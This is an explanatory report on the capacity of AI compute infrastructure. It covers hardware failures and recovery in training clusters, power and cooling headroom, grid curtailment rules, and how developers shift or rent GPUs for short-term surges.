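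The interval between saves matters much more when a cluster fails every few hours. Kokolis and colleagues estimated that a 12,000-GPU job on Meta's less reliable research cluster could reach 90% effective training time only if saves took around ten seconds or the failure rate fell by about 85%. Developers have since made saves much less disruptive. Reflection AI first copied Beam's state from the GPUs to the servers' main memory, then wrote it to storage while training continued. It reported that saving a 7.7-terabyte checkpoint every 250 steps caused negligible delay.

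### Finding the fault

While operators look for a faulty machine, thousands of working chips may be idle. In March 2025, when staff at Microsoft Research restarted jobs by hand, recovery took an average of 2.5 hours. In the early months, jobs on more than 1,440 accelerators had a median of 2.7 hours between failures. A job that repeatedly ran for 2.7 hours and then took 2.5 hours to recover would be stopped nearly half the time. By July, software was handling almost all hardware failures, and the average recovery took about ten minutes. With the same 2.7 hours between failures, the job would then run 94% of the time.

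Faults that leave a job hanging are harder to catch than crashes. A bug in Nvidia's communication software hid network card failures from Reflection AI's training program, so the job stood still until a timer ended it. Some Microsoft jobs hung for more than 30 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues built a tool that works out which machine the others are waiting for. In tests with about 1,500 deliberately caused faults, it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and narrowed the search to a few candidates in the rest.

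Automatic restarts help most at night and on weekends. In *From Detection to Recovery*, the median stoppage was 3.3 hours when people restarted the job and 1.9 hours when software did, although only 4 of 12 automatic restarts succeeded. Manual recoveries took up to 53 hours. Automatic restarts can't fix a persistent fault, and one job restarted 30 times in a row without success.

The faults that waste the most work may be those that let training continue but spoil the result. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and some investigations took several days. Microsoft Research lost 15 days of training while developing its model, because badly chosen starting values made training unstable much later. Such faults reduce goodput retroactively, because the steps look useful until someone finds the error.

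### Spare machines

A job that needs every machine in the cluster has to wait for a repair after each hardware failure. Solar Open's cluster had 63 servers for a job that needed 60, but the three spares were often busy. Operators sometimes kept suspect servers out of the main run by running small jobs on them. Once, replacement hardware arrived without valid software licenses, and restarts failed for hours because fewer than 60 servers were available.

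The average number of machines out of service equals the number that fail each day multiplied by the days it takes to return one to service. In March 2025 Microsoft Research needed 55.5 hours to detect a faulty server and check its replacement. At 5.5 disruptions a day, each affecting one server, about 13 servers would be out of service on average. By August the process took five hours, which would reduce the average to about one. Both estimates assume that replacements are available immediately. A cluster needs more spares than the average because several machines may fail on the same day.

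Spares add to the hardware a run requires. Reflection AI held back eight GPUs in each rack, so Beam's 6,144 chips came from racks holding 6,912. The run delivered 14% of the peak of the chips it used, but about 12% of the peak of all the chips in those racks, although the spares did other work in the meantime.

The time saved by keeping spare GPUs depends on how a job switches to them. Salpekar and colleagues found that handing back all the GPUs and requesting a new set could take five minutes, while keeping a few on standby removed most of that delay. *PHOENIX* (2026) describes a system that swaps in a replacement without restarting the whole job. The system recovered in under 40 seconds, compared with an average of 150 seconds for a restart from a checkpoint. Its recovery time rose from 17 seconds on 32 GPUs to 30 seconds on 512, the most tested, so its advantage on a cluster of 10,000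 or more is uncertain.

### Slow machines

A machine can also slow a run without failing. Liu and colleagues describe a case in Amazon's clusters in which a GPU's network adapter broke, and the communication software sent its traffic through another GPU's adapter without raising an alarm. The job continued, but each step took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4. Poor processor settings slowed other jobs by up to 15%.

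With only standard hardware tests, Amazon's training jobs had an average MFU of 5% and ran for 6.6 hours between failures. After the company added continuous monitoring and longer tests of suspect machines, MFU rose to 17% and the time between failures to 16.7 hours. These figures come from several months of production work, so other changes may have contributed. If the monitoring caused most of the improvement, Amazon had been losing far more computing work to slow machines than to restarts.

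Removing a slow machine usually means restarting the job, which also takes time. Amazon waits for the next checkpoint if a machine slows the job by about 10%, and restarts immediately if the slowdown is 20% or more. Beam's figures suggest that these thresholds are sensible. Beam lost about 44 minutes of full-speed work per restart, not counting repeated steps, and the next failure was on average 4.7 hours away. A 10% slowdown would waste 28 minutes over that time, so it would be better to wait and replace the machine at the next failure. A 20% slowdown would waste 56 minutes, so it would be better to restart immediately.

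A few servers often cause a large share of a cluster's problems. In the Solar Open cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from the main job. Kokolis and colleagues searched Meta's two research clusters for servers that failed repeatedly and found 40, which made up less than 2% of either cluster. After Meta removed them, the share of large jobs that failed dropped from 14% to 4%.

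### Why the published percentages don't match

Many of these reports include a headline percentage for how well a cluster was used, but the figures measure different things.

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | 77.0% | Share of 21.9 days spent on steps kept in the final model |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 95–97% | Effective training time of one recurring job |
| Kokolis and colleagues | about 90% | Estimated productive share of long jobs, counting time in the queue |
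| Microsoft Research | 94.45% | Share of all chip-hours in July 2025 in which chips were in use |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 96.6% | Share of time in which a 60-server job occupied the cluster |
| Liu and colleagues | 17% | Average MFU |

A cluster can be in use almost all the time and still make slow progress. Solar Open's 96.6% includes the half-hour spent loading the model after each restart and the steps the job had to repeat. Microsoft's figure also measures occupancy, and it describes the cluster after months of improvement. The average from March to July was about 75%. In March, Microsoft had assigned jobs to only 13% of the available chip-hours, so most of the 7.9-fold improvement it reports came from assigning jobs to more of those hours.

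MFU figures can be just as misleading. Microsoft's 21.08% was almost the same as Beam's steady 21%, but it was the highest value reached after 12 weeks of tuning, up from about 10%. Actual throughput averaged 85% of its best level until engineers fixed two causes of uneven delays among the machines, and 98% afterward.

A fairer comparison uses the number of training tokens to calculate the arithmetic needed, then divides it by the number of chips and the elapsed time. The result includes every stoppage and slowdown, and doesn't depend on how each company defines its percentages. By this measure, Beam's chips averaged 2.9 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s each over 21.9 days. Microsoft's model used 20 billion parameters per token and trained on 9 trillion tokens with 2,048 chips. If all of that training took place within the 75-day run the company describes, its chips averaged about 0.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each,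 less than a third as much. Some of this gap, which the two MFU figures don't reveal, may reflect a slower chip.

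## How long can electricity and cooling support a surge?

Running more chips, or running the same chips faster, takes more electricity and produces more heat. Electrical equipment can exceed its ratings for seconds or minutes, and large batteries can supply extra power for a few hours. A surge that lasts for weeks needs more power from the grid or generators.

### From the grid to the chip

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data center with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. Its IT power budget, which covers computing equipment but not cooling, is 150 MW. Electricity from the grid passes through main switchboards, smaller switchboards and then power panels before reaching the racks. Circuit breakers cut the power if an overload is too large or lasts too long.

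| Stage | Rated or planned power | Time limit above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Whole site | 150 MW for computing | Utilities check use over 5 to 15 minutes |
| Main switchboard | about 3 MW | One minute at 15% over, 45 seconds at 20% over |
| Power panel | 197.5 kW | 17 minutes at 10% over, one minute at 40% over |
| Rack of 36 GPUs | 49.2 kW | Depends on the panel |
| GPU | 1,020 watts | About 50 milliseconds |

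The time limits for the site and the GPU are general ones from *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. A site that uses much more or less electricity than planned may have to pay a penalty or cut its use.

A panel that runs 10% over its rating for 17 minutes supplies extra energy equal to 1.7 minutes at its rated power. At 40% over, it supplies only 24 seconds' worth before the breaker trips. Neither overload adds much to a day's computing, and Meta normally stays below the ratings. Its software averages the load over seven seconds and starts lowering GPU power when a panel or switchboard reaches 97% of its limit. In one test, engineers lowered a panel's limit and ran a high-priority job on some of its servers for a minute. The software held the GPUs that were running other jobs at reduced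 power for six minutes after the surge ended.

Meta also limits its GB200 chips to less power than they can use. Each can draw up to 1,200 watts, but Meta planned for 960 to fit more chips into the same power budget, and later raised the limit to 1,020. Meta projected that a chip would be only about 4% faster at 1,200 watts than at 960. Raising all 83,000 chips from 960 to 1,200 watts would take another 20 MW, or 13% of the site's power budget. Extra electricity is therefore much more useful to a developer that has idle chips to switch on than to one whose chips are all running.

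Some of the existing supply is hard to use because racks don't divide evenly among the switchboards. More than half of Meta's main switchboards had at least 160 kW to spare, but 13% had less than 50 kW. A job that spans the whole site can raise its chips' power only as far as the most heavily loaded switchboard allows. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that this imbalance leaves 5% to 10% of the power unused.

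### Why AI training needs more headroom

Operators of ordinary data centers plan for 25% to 50% less power than their equipment's nameplate rating, the maximum listed by its maker. They can do this because servers running different programs peak at different times, and most software rarely pushes a server to its maximum. The figures come from *Electrical considerations with large AI compute* (Bizo, 2025), a report for the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centers.

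The GPUs in a training job reach peak power at almost the same time. Nvidia's standard GB200 rack has 72 GPUs and a maximum rating of 132 kW. Bizo estimates that the rack's power draw can jump from 60 or 70 kW to more than 150 kW, with worst-case overloads of up to 20%. The chips briefly exceed their normal limit after a lull because they have some room left in their heat and power budgets.

In Bizo's simulation of a small cluster, average power stayed below the rating, but the peaks exceeded it. Racks don't peak at exactly the same time, and storage and network equipment draws steadier power, so Bizo considers a margin of 10% to 15% enough for a whole cluster. Without that margin, training could overload the equipment millions of times a year. Manufacturers test electrical parts for occasional overloads, not constantly repeated ones, and parts that heat up faster than they cool can eventually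 fail.

### Reserves that last seconds, hours or days

Capacitors, which store electric charge, cover the shortest gaps. A GB200 rack that spent half of each second at 150 kW and the other half at 65 kW would need about 21 kilojoules of storage to keep its draw from the grid steady. That is enough energy to run the rack at 132 kW for a sixth of a second.

Batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keep servers running after a grid failure until the generators take over. These batteries typically last five minutes, according to *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025). For a 100 MW load, five minutes requires about 8.3 MWh of storage. A developer that used all of it on a surge would have no battery power left for an outage.

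Larger battery installations can deliver hundreds of megawatts within seconds. Suppose a site has a grid limit of 300 MW and enough idle chips to use another 100 MW. Running those chips for four hours takes 400 MWh of stored energy, and running them for a week takes 16,800 MWh, or 42 times as much. If computing rises in proportion to power, the four-hour surge adds 80 minutes' worth of normal work, which is less than 0.3% of what the site does in three weeks.

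The battery then has to recharge. If it returns 90% of the energy put into it, refilling it takes about 444 MWh. A site that always runs at its grid limit would have to cut computing by about 7% for the next 20 hours to free up that energy. Over the day, it would do slightly less work than if it had never surged. A battery raises total output only when the site would otherwise leave some of its grid power unused, for instance at night.

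Stored cooling, usually a tank of chilled water, can absorb heat for minutes or hours. A cubic meter of water absorbs 11.6 kWh as it warms by 10 °C, so absorbing 100 MW of heat for four hours would take about 34,000 cubic meters, or nearly 14 Olympic swimming pools. A smaller tank can still help by letting the operator turn off the chillers for a while and use their electricity for computing. Meta plans 300 kW of cooling for every 2.7 MW of IT power. In those proportions, turning off the chillers would increase the power available for computing by at most 11%, and by less in practice because fans and pumps have to keep running.

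Backup generators can run for days if fuel keeps arriving. At a quarter of a liter of diesel per kWh, supplying 100 MW for a week would take 4.2 million liters, or about 140 large road tankers. Permits can be a tighter limit. Under the US federal air rules in force in 2025, emergency generators could run for as long as an emergency lasted, but speeding up model training didn't count as an emergency. The rules allowed only 100 hours a year for testing, maintenance and a few other purposes.

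Generators are also poorly suited to the swings in a training load. Bizo gives the example of a site whose load repeatedly jumps from about half of its design capacity to more than 80% within a second, then drops back two seconds later. Even engines large enough for the peak may wear out early or fail under such a load.

### Smoothing the load swings

A training job alternates between calculation, when the GPUs draw nearly their maximum power, and communication, when they may draw little more than they do at idle. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for racks, reports that an H100's power draw drops by 80% almost instantaneously. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues quote Meta as describing power swings on the order of tens of megawatts during its Llama 3 work. According to Nvidia, power plants can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a jump in demand.

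The frequency of power swings can cause as much trouble as their size. Choukse and colleagues found that most of the power variation in one large H100 job occurred between 0.2 and 3 times a second. Long transmission lines and neighboring generators have natural frequencies in that range, so repeated swings can cause growing oscillations. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida whose output varied by about 200 MW set off grid oscillations that stopped only when operators disconnected the plant. Utilities may therefore limit how fast a site's load changes, how far it moves in a short time and how much it varies at particular frequencies.

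Operators can lower the peaks with power caps, raise the low points with extra work, or use storage to cover the difference.

| Method | Cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Power cap cut from 1,200 to 1,000 watts (Meta, projected) | 5% of each GPU's speed | Leaves the low points unchanged |
| Filler work (Microsoft) | Under 5% of training speed | Needs constant monitoring |
| Filler work (Meta) | Under 3% of training speed | Wastes energy |
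| Power floor at 90% of the GPU's rating | 10.5% more energy, in a simulation | Still leaves a 20% range |
| Storage in each rack | Extra hardware | Expensive to size for starts and stops |

Filler work is arithmetic done only to keep the GPUs busy. Microsoft's program reads GPU activity every millisecond and starts multiplying matrices when activity falls, which takes considerable processor time. Meta's monitoring was too slow for that, so its program runs all the time and backs off when its own instructions slow down, a sign that the training job needs the chip. It can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU. A 3% loss of speed adds about 15 hours to a three-week run, and a 5% loss adds 25. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the energy for filler work at a gigawatt site costs tens of millions of dollars a year.

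The GB200 can also keep its power draw above a chosen floor. The floor can be set as high as 90% of the GB200's rating, but brief peaks can still reach at least 110%. If a utility allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW, the floor alone couldn't keep the job within that limit. Holding the floor also uses extra energy, which matters most when a site runs on stored fuel. Using 10.5% more energy would make the fuel run out almost a tenth sooner.

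Storage avoids this waste by charging while the GPUs communicate and discharging while they calculate. It can also lower a job's peak draw, which could leave room for more chips on the same grid connection. The start or end of a job is harder to cover. If a 132 kW rack suddenly loses 80% of its load and its draw from the grid falls evenly over 40 seconds, the storage has to absorb about 0.6 kWh, roughly 100 times what the rack needed for its half-second swings. Choukse and colleagues recommend storage for the regular swings and GPU controls for the rarer changes when jobs start or end.

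### When the grid operator can order a cut

Some of a site's grid power may be available only part of the time. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT is setting up connections with two power levels for sites of 75 MW or more. Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026) describes a firm level that the site can always draw and a higher level that it can use only if it cuts back when ERCOT tells it to. A developer can count on the firm level for a long campaign. The power above that level is burst capacity, and how long it lasts depends on conditions across the grid.

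State law adds other ways to reduce a site's draw. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, from 2025, lets ERCOT have utilities order a large site to run its backup generators or reduce its load, if the generators can cover at least half of the site's demand. ERCOT can do this during or just before an energy emergency, once it has used nearly all its other options. The law doesn't excuse the site from emissions limits. Most large customers connected after 2025 must also have equipment that lets the utility cut them off when it is cutting power to customers generally.

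The law also creates a program in which large sites can offer to cut their demand. They get at least 24 hours' notice, but must stay at the lower level until the emergency ends or ERCOT can safely restore the load. The law sets no maximum number of hours for this program or for the emergency orders. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) reports that an order for one data center beside a wind farm requires rapid cuts in grid emergencies.

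Regulators also worry about data centers that disconnect from the grid without being told to. A UPS may switch a data center to its generators after several voltage dips in a row, and in July 2024 a line fault in Virginia caused 1.5 GW of data centers to disconnect. Texas approved rules in July 2026 on how data centers must ride through such disturbances (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*).

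New grid power is hard to get at short notice. In September 2026, Texas regulators adopted connection standards softer than those they had proposed in March (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). But in August ERCOT had paused approvals to switch on data centers of 75 MW or more while it carried out an audit. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by November 28 that the pause had ended. ERCOT's reports are due on December 10.

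### What a power cut costs

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of software from the company Emerald AI on 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs in Phoenix. On two days in May 2025, the cluster cut its power use by 25% for three hours during peak local electricity demand. The software did this without batteries, by slowing some jobs and pausing others. The cluster took 15 minutes to ramp down and another 15 to ramp back up.

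Every job stayed within its agreed limits, but those limits were generous. In one mix of work, 26 of the 32 servers ran jobs that were allowed to lose up to 25% or 50% of their average speed over three to six hours. The trial showed that a cluster can protect urgent work by delaying other work, which still has to be finished later.

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial in London that tested quicker and longer power cuts. Over five days, a cluster of 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs responded to 22 events, some without warning. It cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds in one case, and held reductions of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours in others. High-priority jobs kept nearly all their speed. In a separate US test, the company moved 10% of a model's live traffic from Virginia to Illinois, so users could still get answers while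 one site reduced its load.

Both clusters ran many small jobs. When a single training run fills a cluster, there is no lower-priority work to pause, so all of the chips may have to slow down together. Meta projects that cutting a GB200's power by 25%, from 1,200 to 900 watts, would slow it by 12%. GPUs account for a little over 70% of the rack's power, so the rack would save about 18%. Chips that already run at lower power would probably lose more speed for the same saving.

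Colangelo and colleagues cite estimates that cutting power use by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for 100 GW of new data centers in the US. Two hundred hours is 2.3% of a year, although they describe it as far less than 1%. The cuts would reduce annual energy use by about 0.6%. But if all 200 hours fell within one 30-day campaign, and computing fell in proportion to power, the campaign would lose about 7% of its work.

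### Hot weather

In hot weather, cooling needs more power, which leaves less for computing. At one of Meta's main switchboards, the daily peak in cooling power rose in the summer of 2025 and sometimes exceeded the planned level. If cooling took 400 kW instead of the planned 300 kW on a fully loaded 3 MW switchboard, the computing equipment would have to use 100 kW less, a cut of about 4% from its planned power.

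Warm air can also slow the chips directly. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which it published in 2024, throughput varied by 1–2% over the day because higher midday temperatures affected the GPUs' clock speeds. A 2% slowdown for eight hours every day would reduce average output by about 0.7%.

Requests to cut power can come on the same hot afternoons. The Phoenix trial followed peak demand at two Arizona utilities, where air conditioning drives up electricity use. A three-week run that cut its power by 25% for three hours on each of ten afternoons would lose 7.5 hours of full-speed work, or about 1.5% of the run, if its speed fell in proportion.

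## How much extra computing can a developer move or rent for a few weeks?

Batteries and faster clocks add almost nothing over several weeks, so a surge of that length needs more chips. A developer can move them from its other work or rent them. Moving chips can multiply the computing available to one project, but it leaves less for the others. The big clouds' standard short-term rentals add only about 1% to the largest developers' fleets.

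### Serving, experiments and training runs

Developers split their machines between serving customers, running experiments and doing large training runs, but they rarely publish the proportions. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives estimates for Anthropic. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models. These are shares of spending, so the shares of chips may differ.

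Research gets about 2.5 times as much computing as serving, so if Anthropic moved 10% of its research computing to serving, serving capacity would grow by about 25%. Moving 10% of serving capacity to research would add only 4% to research.

A developer can also concentrate its research machines on one project. Suppose a training run normally gets 10% of them. Raising its share to 50% gives it five times as many chips, while the other projects together lose 44% of theirs.

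| Machines | What a move displaces | Time to free them |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | Customers' requests and the revenue from them | Seconds to minutes when demand is low |
| Experiments | Results that shape later models | Minutes if the jobs can stop, hours if they have to finish |
| Large training runs | The model's completion date | Minutes, plus up to an hour of lost speed after the restart |

Experiments are usually the easiest to interrupt, because the jobs are small and no customer notices. But the developer then has less evidence when designing a model months later. A large training run is harder to shrink, because its software divides the model among a fixed set of chips. Pausing a run the size of Beam's (6,144 chips) for a week would free about 1.03 million chip-hours and delay the model by slightly more than a week.

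### Lending serving machines at night

Demand from users falls at night, but training can run at any hour. The Chinese developer DeepSeek serves its models on all its available machines during the busiest hours and moves some of them to research and training at night. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reprints DeepSeek's figures for one 24-hour period in late February 2025. Its V3 and R1 models used 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average. With eight Nvidia H800 GPUs per server, that is 2,224 GPUs at the peak and 1,814 on average.

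DeepSeek's average use is 410 GPUs below its peak, a gap of 18%. If all of that slack came in eight hours of the night, DeepSeek could lend 1,230 GPUs for those hours. Three weeks of similar days would give research about 207,000 GPU-hours. Because the GPUs become free again every night, they count as sustained capacity over any period of several days. They suit jobs that can stop each morning better than a large run that needs the same chips all day.

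DeepSeek keeps the machines on serving during the day for financial reasons. According to Wenxuecity (2025), the company put the day's computing cost at $87,072, or $2 per GPU-hour. If it had charged R1's price for every token, it would have earned $562,027, or about $13 per GPU-hour. Its actual revenue was much lower, because V3 was cheaper, many people used the models for free and prices fell at night. But a busy daytime GPU could still earn far more than it cost.

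Other services may have more spare capacity. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, examined a day of Microsoft's traffic in which the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average load. A service with just enough machines for that minute would leave 41% of its capacity unused on average. The researchers also replayed a day of real requests on eight H800 GPUs running a small model, and average compute utilization was 18.9%. Eight GPUs are too few to show how busy a whole fleet is. A company that already lends machines at night also has less capacity left to lend.

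### How quickly a machine can change jobs

Gao and colleagues wanted to use spare serving capacity for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training software adjusts the model based on the results. Each complete attempt, called a rollout, is a form of inference, so serving machines can run it. Rollouts took up more than 70% of training time in the tests.

Returning a GPU from rollouts to serving took tens of seconds, because the software had to reload the customer-facing model and restart. That delay is trivial over three weeks but too long for live traffic. In one five-minute sample, the busiest second had more than four times the average load. Gao and colleagues therefore kept both models in memory and held back rollouts when customers needed the GPU. With 16 to 64 serving GPUs available to help, training ran 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as on systems with a fixed set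 of GPUs, and the service still met its response-time targets.

Keeping two models loaded on a GPU that serves customers leaves less memory for its KV cache, the stored intermediate results for text the model has already processed. *ModelLess* (2026) warns that a large second model would sharply reduce the amount of text the service could handle. Its system hands over whole GPUs instead, which takes seconds.

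Distance adds another delay when the serving machines are in a different data center from the training cluster, because reinforcement learning has to send them an updated model repeatedly. Gao and colleagues measured transfers of up to 145 seconds. Sending only the parameters that had changed, fewer than 5% of the model's total at each update, took less than 20 seconds even on a slow link. Evaluating a finished model avoids most of this delay because the developer sends the model only once.

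### What keeps machines where they are

Some machines run a new job badly or can't run it at all. Anthropic uses Nvidia and AMD GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. These need different low-level software, so a job can expand only onto chips for which the company has a working version of that software.

Networks also limit what a group of chips can do together. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, also develops AI models and owns the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis. Citing Bloomberg, Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away. Communication delays, aging network equipment and a mixture of chip generations made the site hard to use for SpaceX's own models. These problems matter less for serving models, because each copy needs only a small group of chips and can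 answer requests independently.

Data rules can tie a service to a region. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Anthropic wrote that customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need computing in their own region. Anthropic can't free machines in Europe by sending those customers' requests to the US. It could still use the European machines for research at night, if the research didn't involve restricted data.

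Rental contracts may restrict moves too. AWS doesn't let customers move or split its short-term blocks of GPUs. Customers who reserve Google's v5e, an older TPU, must choose between batch work, such as training, and serving. A serving reservation can include at most eight chips.

### OpenAI's reallocations

OpenAI had to move computing quickly in March 2025, when its new image generator became popular within days. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs*, reported that the company temporarily limited how many images people could make. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the company had also borrowed computing from its research division and slowed the release of other features. According to Okemwa, in *Sam Altman says "OpenAI was forced to do a lot of unnatural things"*, Altman added that the company didn't have hundreds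 of thousands of idle GPUs to use.

OpenAI hasn't published how many GPUs it moved or for how long, so the size of its reserve can't be estimated from this case. The case does show that research machines could help serve a sudden surge in demand, but weren't enough to avoid limits on users.

In 2026 OpenAI closed its video app Sora, partly to free computing for coding and business products that would use a new model. *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, also quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, as saying she spends "a lot of time" looking for last-minute computing. Closing a product frees its machines permanently, which raises the sustained capacity available to the remaining products. Pausing it for a few weeks would free the same machines for a burst, but it would disappoint the app's users, and OpenAI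 would then have to win them back.

### Renting for a few weeks

The cheapest way to rent a large amount of computing is usually to reserve it for years. Anthropic makes such commitments well in advance. It attributes the growth in its revenue per dollar of computing to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported in September 2026 that about 80% of Anthropic's planned spending either couldn't be canceled or had to be paid whether or not it used the machines. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* put its long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion by November.

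A developer can reserve a block of machines for a few weeks, with fixed start and end dates. AWS and Google both sell such reservations.

| | AWS Capacity Blocks | Google Cloud calendar mode |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single reservation | 64 servers, with up to 512 GPUs or 1,024 Trainium chips | 80 servers with 640 GPUs, or 1,024 TPU chips |
| Length | 1 to 14 days, or whole weeks up to 182 days | 1 to 90 days |
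| Shortest notice | 30 minutes | 87 hours for GPUs, 6 hours for TPUs |
| Cancellation | Not allowed | Not allowed |

AWS lets customers book servers up to eight weeks ahead. It limits each organization to a total of 256 servers on any date, or 2,048 GPUs at eight per server (*Capacity Blocks for ML*). It offers blocks only in certain lengths, so a developer that needs 16 days has to book 21 or combine shorter blocks (*How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*). Google Cloud limits the size of each request, and shows customers which GPUs will be free over the next 60 days and which TPUs over the next 120 (*About future reservation requests in calendar mode*).

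The limits don't guarantee that machines will be available. Google rejects a request if the chosen zone is full, and AWS doesn't offer 64-server blocks of every type in every region. The end date is firm. AWS starts shutting down the servers half an hour before the block ends, so a training job has to save its work before then.

Using AWS's full allowance of 2,048 GPUs for three weeks would provide 1.03 million GPU-hours, as many chip-hours as a developer would free by pausing a run of Beam's size for one week. Renting that many GPUs would about triple the capacity of a laboratory with 1,000 of its own, while a developer with 200,000 could get about as many by moving 1% of its fleet from other work.

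Cloud providers also rent machines on demand, with no fixed end date, if any are free. Interruptible or "spot" machines normally cost less, but the provider can take them back at short notice. Gao and colleagues found that repeatedly losing spot GPUs and setting up new ones could take up more than 20% of training time in reinforcement learning. Spot machines also become scarce when demand is high, so a developer can't count on them to meet a deadline. They suit evaluations better than large training runs, because losing a machine interrupts only the tests it was running.

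### Prices and contract lengths in 2026

The hourly price of renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose 48% in the two months to April 2026, from $2.75 to $4.08, according to Ornn, a company that tracks GPU rents. Some of this rise was a recovery from the first quarter, when prices for the B200, a Blackwell chip, had fallen to about 23% below their January level, according to a Russian article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). If $2.75 was the low point, the April price was about 14% above January's.

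Prices kept rising after April. In Ornn's October data, the B200 was more than twice its January price, up 111% according to the Russian article and 120% according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The older H100 had risen by 54% or 35%, depending on the report. On November 28, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour and the newer B300 at $10.85. These are "implied" prices and may not be directly comparable with Ornn's. At face value, renting 1,000 B200s for three weeks would have cost $1.4 million in February, $2.1 million in April and $4.8 million in late November.

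Minimum contracts also grew longer. In late 2025 CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, raised its prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years instead of one. A developer that needed machines for only three weeks would have to pay for three years, 52 times as long. The extra time would be wasted unless the developer could find other work for the machines or rent them to someone else.

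Shortages make it hard to predict how much extra computing a developer can rent for a few weeks. J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, said in April that customers had already claimed all the data center power available through 2026. A developer that can afford 10,000 extra GPUs may therefore be unable to find them in one place. Separate groups of a few hundred GPUs would still be useful for evaluations or small experiments.

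### Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1

A developer can add much more capacity when someone has a finished data center to rent. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1. It expected to get more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month. That is over 100 times as many GPUs as AWS allows in short-term blocks. SpaceX had already built and powered the site, so Anthropic didn't have to wait for construction. Anthropic planned to use the machines to serve Claude subscribers, and it raised their usage limits the same day.

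By June the agreement had grown to cover about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and its newer neighbor, Colossus II, for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. That is about $5.30 per GPU-hour for a mixture of chips. SpaceX kept some capacity for itself and was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II, according to its May stock market filing, which Willison (2026) quotes.

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that either could leave the deal before its 2029 end date by giving 90 days' notice after the first three months. That fits Musk's description of the deal as a 180-day lease. The Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic* reported that Musk also warned SpaceX "might need it back".

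By October the companies had expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expected in December. Ending either agreement takes 90 days' notice, which neither side can give until January 2027 under one and March 2027 under the other. The agreements can therefore end no sooner than early April and late May 2027, roughly 11 and 13 months after Anthropic's announcement.

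Anthropic could therefore keep the new GPUs throughout any campaign of a few weeks or months, so they added to its sustained capacity even though they arrived as quickly as burst capacity would.

The lease had the opposite effect on SpaceX, which can reclaim the machines only after the notice period, too late for a surge next month. SpaceX told US regulators that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". It already had another large customer in Google, which pays $920 million a month for computing and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*.

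### What a surge costs

A developer with a large fleet can redirect far more computing than one with a small fleet, and it doesn't need a cloud company's permission. Under long contracts, redirecting machines doesn't change the monthly bill, but the developer also has a reason to keep every machine busy. Anthropic describes itself as having "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more customer demand than it could serve. A developer in that position has to give up other work it wanted to do when it redirects machines.

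Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the cost of taking machines from customers. In the first half of 2026 it earned $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving, or almost $7 of revenue for each dollar spent on serving. Taking 10% of serving capacity for three weeks would free about $27 million worth of computing and put up to $188 million of revenue at risk. Even at twice what Anthropic usually pays, renting the same amount of computing would cost about $55 million, if the machines were available.

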